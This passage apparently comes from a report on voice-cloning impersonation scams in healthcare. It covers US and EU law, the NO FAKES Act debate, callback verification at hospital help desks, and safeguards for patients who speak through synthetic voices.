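The law protects mobile phones, home lines, hospitals' emergency lines and the telephones in patients' rooms. It does not list ordinary office landlines, so a cloned-voice call to a hospital's IT help desk may fall outside it. The FCC and the states can take action against illegal callers, and recipients can sue. But in June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that courts hearing such suits need not follow the FCC's reading of the law. A court could therefore reject the FCC's view that a cloned voice is "artificial".

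The FTC's 2024 impersonation rule prohibits posing as a business or government agency, and lets the FTC go directly to federal court to recover victims' money. It covers a caller who claims to represent a hospital, but is harder to apply to someone who impersonates an individual doctor.

At the time, the FTC proposed extending the rule to cover impersonation of individuals and making companies liable if they supply the means for an impersonation scam. Those companies could have included voice-cloning services. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* describes a later petition asking the agency to "recommence" the work, which suggests that the proposal stalled.

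On 24 September 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on whether to update the rule to address advertising platforms' role in promoting impersonation scams. The best-documented fakes of doctors appear in advertisements, so such an update could eventually help more than a rule on telephone calls. But McDermott (2026) explains in *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rule to Crack Down on Platform Facilitation* that the agency is still considering whether to impose any new requirements.

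By late October 2026 the existing rule had helped the FTC win more than $80 million for consumers and take down 19 websites that impersonated the agency, according to Newsroom America. The Consumer Federation of America cites $3.5 billion in reported losses from impersonation scams in 2025, so the sum recovered since 2024 is about 2% of one year's losses. Neither figure separates cloned voices from other methods.

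### Rights in a person's own voice

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives people a property right in their voice that also covers imitations of it. A person can sue someone who publishes an unauthorised clone or distributes a tool whose main purpose is to make one. The act has exceptions for news, scholarship, satire and parody. In 2025 the Danish government proposed changing copyright law to let people demand the removal of realistic imitations of their body or voice.

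The NO FAKES Act would give people across the United States a legal right to control computer-generated copies of their voices. The U.S. Senate's version, the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), which a committee approved in June, would apply to any "highly realistic" computer-generated voice that listeners can readily identify as a particular person's. Anyone who knowingly made such a clone available to the public without permission could be sued.

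Several details would affect the cases in this field:

- **Private calls.** The bill is about making a clone available to the public. A cloned voice that rings one relative or one ward would probably not count.
- **General cloning tools.** Suppliers would be liable only for products designed, marketed or mainly useful for copying specific people without permission. An all-purpose model such as Qwen3-TTS would probably be safe.
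- **Repeat uploads.** After a valid complaint, sites that host users' uploads would have to remove other copies with the same digital fingerprint. A scammer who generated a slightly different video would get a new fingerprint.
- **Hidden advertisements.** Complaints have to identify where the fake is. Perumal could not give Facebook a web address for the advertisement that used her voice, so she might have the same problem again.

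The bill would also change consent forms. While the speaker is alive, a licence to use their clone could last at most ten years and would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A form that allowed "future research" in general might not be specific enough. Clones made under a valid licence could stay in use on the same terms after it expired, so a laboratory would not have to withdraw an existing dataset.

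Universities would have considerable protection. The bill excludes accredited nonprofit educational institutions and their employees if they act without any commercial purpose, and it separately excludes uses for genuine scholarship. Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* describes an exemption for "research institutions", but the June text instead lists libraries, archives and educational institutions. A company's research team or a hospital that is not part of a university might therefore have to rely on the scholarship exception.

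The main objection to the bill is about free speech. When Blackburn tried to pass it without a formal vote on 30 September 2026, fellow Republican Ted Cruz blocked it. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he feared it could apply to satire such as *The Onion*'s, or to the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares. Cruz had voted for the bill in committee that summer. Blackburn denied that it threatened free speech, and Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, said it had already been through hearings and revisions.

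The bill excludes satire and parody, so it would not ban them outright. Cruz's worry is more convincing when applied to platforms. A platform that removes a video after a complaint is protected from liability, while one that leaves it up has to judge whether the satire is "consistent with the public interest". Many would probably remove the video before making that judgment. The bill's procedure for challenging a complaint would help, but a joke about current news may be out of date by the time it is restored. A fake doctor who sells a useless cure is a much easier case, because nobody could seriously call it parody.

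Researchers can also restrict the distribution of cloned voices without waiting for a law. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), a study of software that reasons about who said what, cloned the voices of speakers who had not specifically agreed to it. The researchers accept that a dataset's licence is not consent to cloning, so they release the synthetic audio only to approved, non-commercial users. Those users must sign an agreement that forbids impersonation, attempts to identify the speakers, and the use of the clones in live products. These restrictions keep out casual misusers but do not replace the speakers' consent.

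### Checking a request instead of a voice

Hospitals can stop a voice clone without recognising it. In April 2024, the US health department's cybersecurity centre warned that criminals were ringing hospital help desks, and advised staff to call employees back on the number already on record before resetting a password or registering a new device. It also suggested contacting the employee's supervisor and asking people to come in person for sensitive requests.

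If a caller who sounds like a well-known surgeon asks the help desk to register a new phone, staff can check the request by ending the call and ringing the surgeon on the number in the hospital's own directory. If the surgeon knows nothing about the request, the fraud fails, however good the voice was. Staff must not use a number the caller gives them, because the fraudster would answer it.

A callback can fail if the caller has an excuse not to answer, as in the 2024 cases, where the criminals said their phones were broken. Staff then need another way to verify the caller, such as contacting the supervisor or asking the caller to come to the desk with an identity card. A callback can also fail if a fraudster has changed the number on record or taken over the surgeon's phone line. A hospital can reduce that risk by not relying on numbers changed in the past few days.

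A second factor adds proof that doesn't depend on the voice, such as a code from a device the employee has already registered. Personal details are a poor substitute, since the help desk callers already had them. Insurers that use speaker verification can likewise treat a matching voice as one piece of evidence instead of as a password. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) argues that, for organisations in general, a familiar voice on a call is no longer enough without a further check.

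Callbacks take time, so it makes sense to reserve them for requests that could do serious harm, such as telephoned changes to bank details or to a prescription for a dangerous drug. If 200 of a clinic's 10,000 calls are requests to change bank details, checking those requests at four minutes each would take about 13 hours of staff time. Checking every call would take about 667 hours.

The argument for callbacks is strong but rests more on logic than on measured results. Baydili and colleagues conclude that detection, verification, records of where content came from, and regulation complement one another, but that evidence from real use and over longer periods is limited. The American Medical Association has issued guidelines on deepfakes that impersonate physicians, but it cannot make platforms follow them.

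Some informal evidence comes from Consumer Reports, which asked people whether they had received a call imitating someone they knew. Brookman quotes several replies. A parent in Minnesota heard what sounded like her daughter crying hysterically, then checked a location-sharing app and saw that her daughter was at home. A grandfather was about to send money until it occurred to him that his grandson's mother would have called if the trouble were real.

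A grandparent in New York, however, did not believe a bank teller who said the call was a scam, because the grandparent was sure the voice was the grandson's. People chose to send in these stories, and nobody confirmed that software had produced the voices. Still, they suggest that a warning may not convince someone who thinks they recognize the voice, but that contacting the supposed caller another way can.

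### Patients who depend on a synthetic voice

Safeguards against impersonation can exclude the patients who most need a cloned voice. A live reading like Alania-2's works only if speech recognition software can recognise the speaker's words, and such software often fails on severe dysarthria. Someone with ALS who recorded their voice years ago and can no longer speak could not do the reading. Companies need another way for these patients to prove consent, such as a video call with the patient and a speech therapist.

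The US robocall law, read literally, could also apply to a patient who rings a friend's mobile phone with a speaking device, because the voice is artificial. In August 2024, the FCC proposed an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use technology to talk on the telephone.

In the EU, the duty to disclose a deepfake does not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a patient can call a relative without first announcing that the voice is synthetic. The device's maker must still mark the audio as synthetic in a form that software can detect, so clinics should not block marked audio automatically.

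In *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (2026), deaf and hard-of-hearing participants worried about who could store, access and use their cloned voices. They also knew that a voice can affect how seriously other people take them. They proposed safeguards including explicit consent, openness about when a voice is synthetic, and accountability for misuse.

A health service can meet most of these needs by agreeing with each patient in advance on how to confirm requests. The patient's record could note that they speak through a device and prefer staff to confirm requests by text message or through the patient website. Staff would then have a reason not to hang up on a synthetic voice, and could check the request without requiring the patient to speak.
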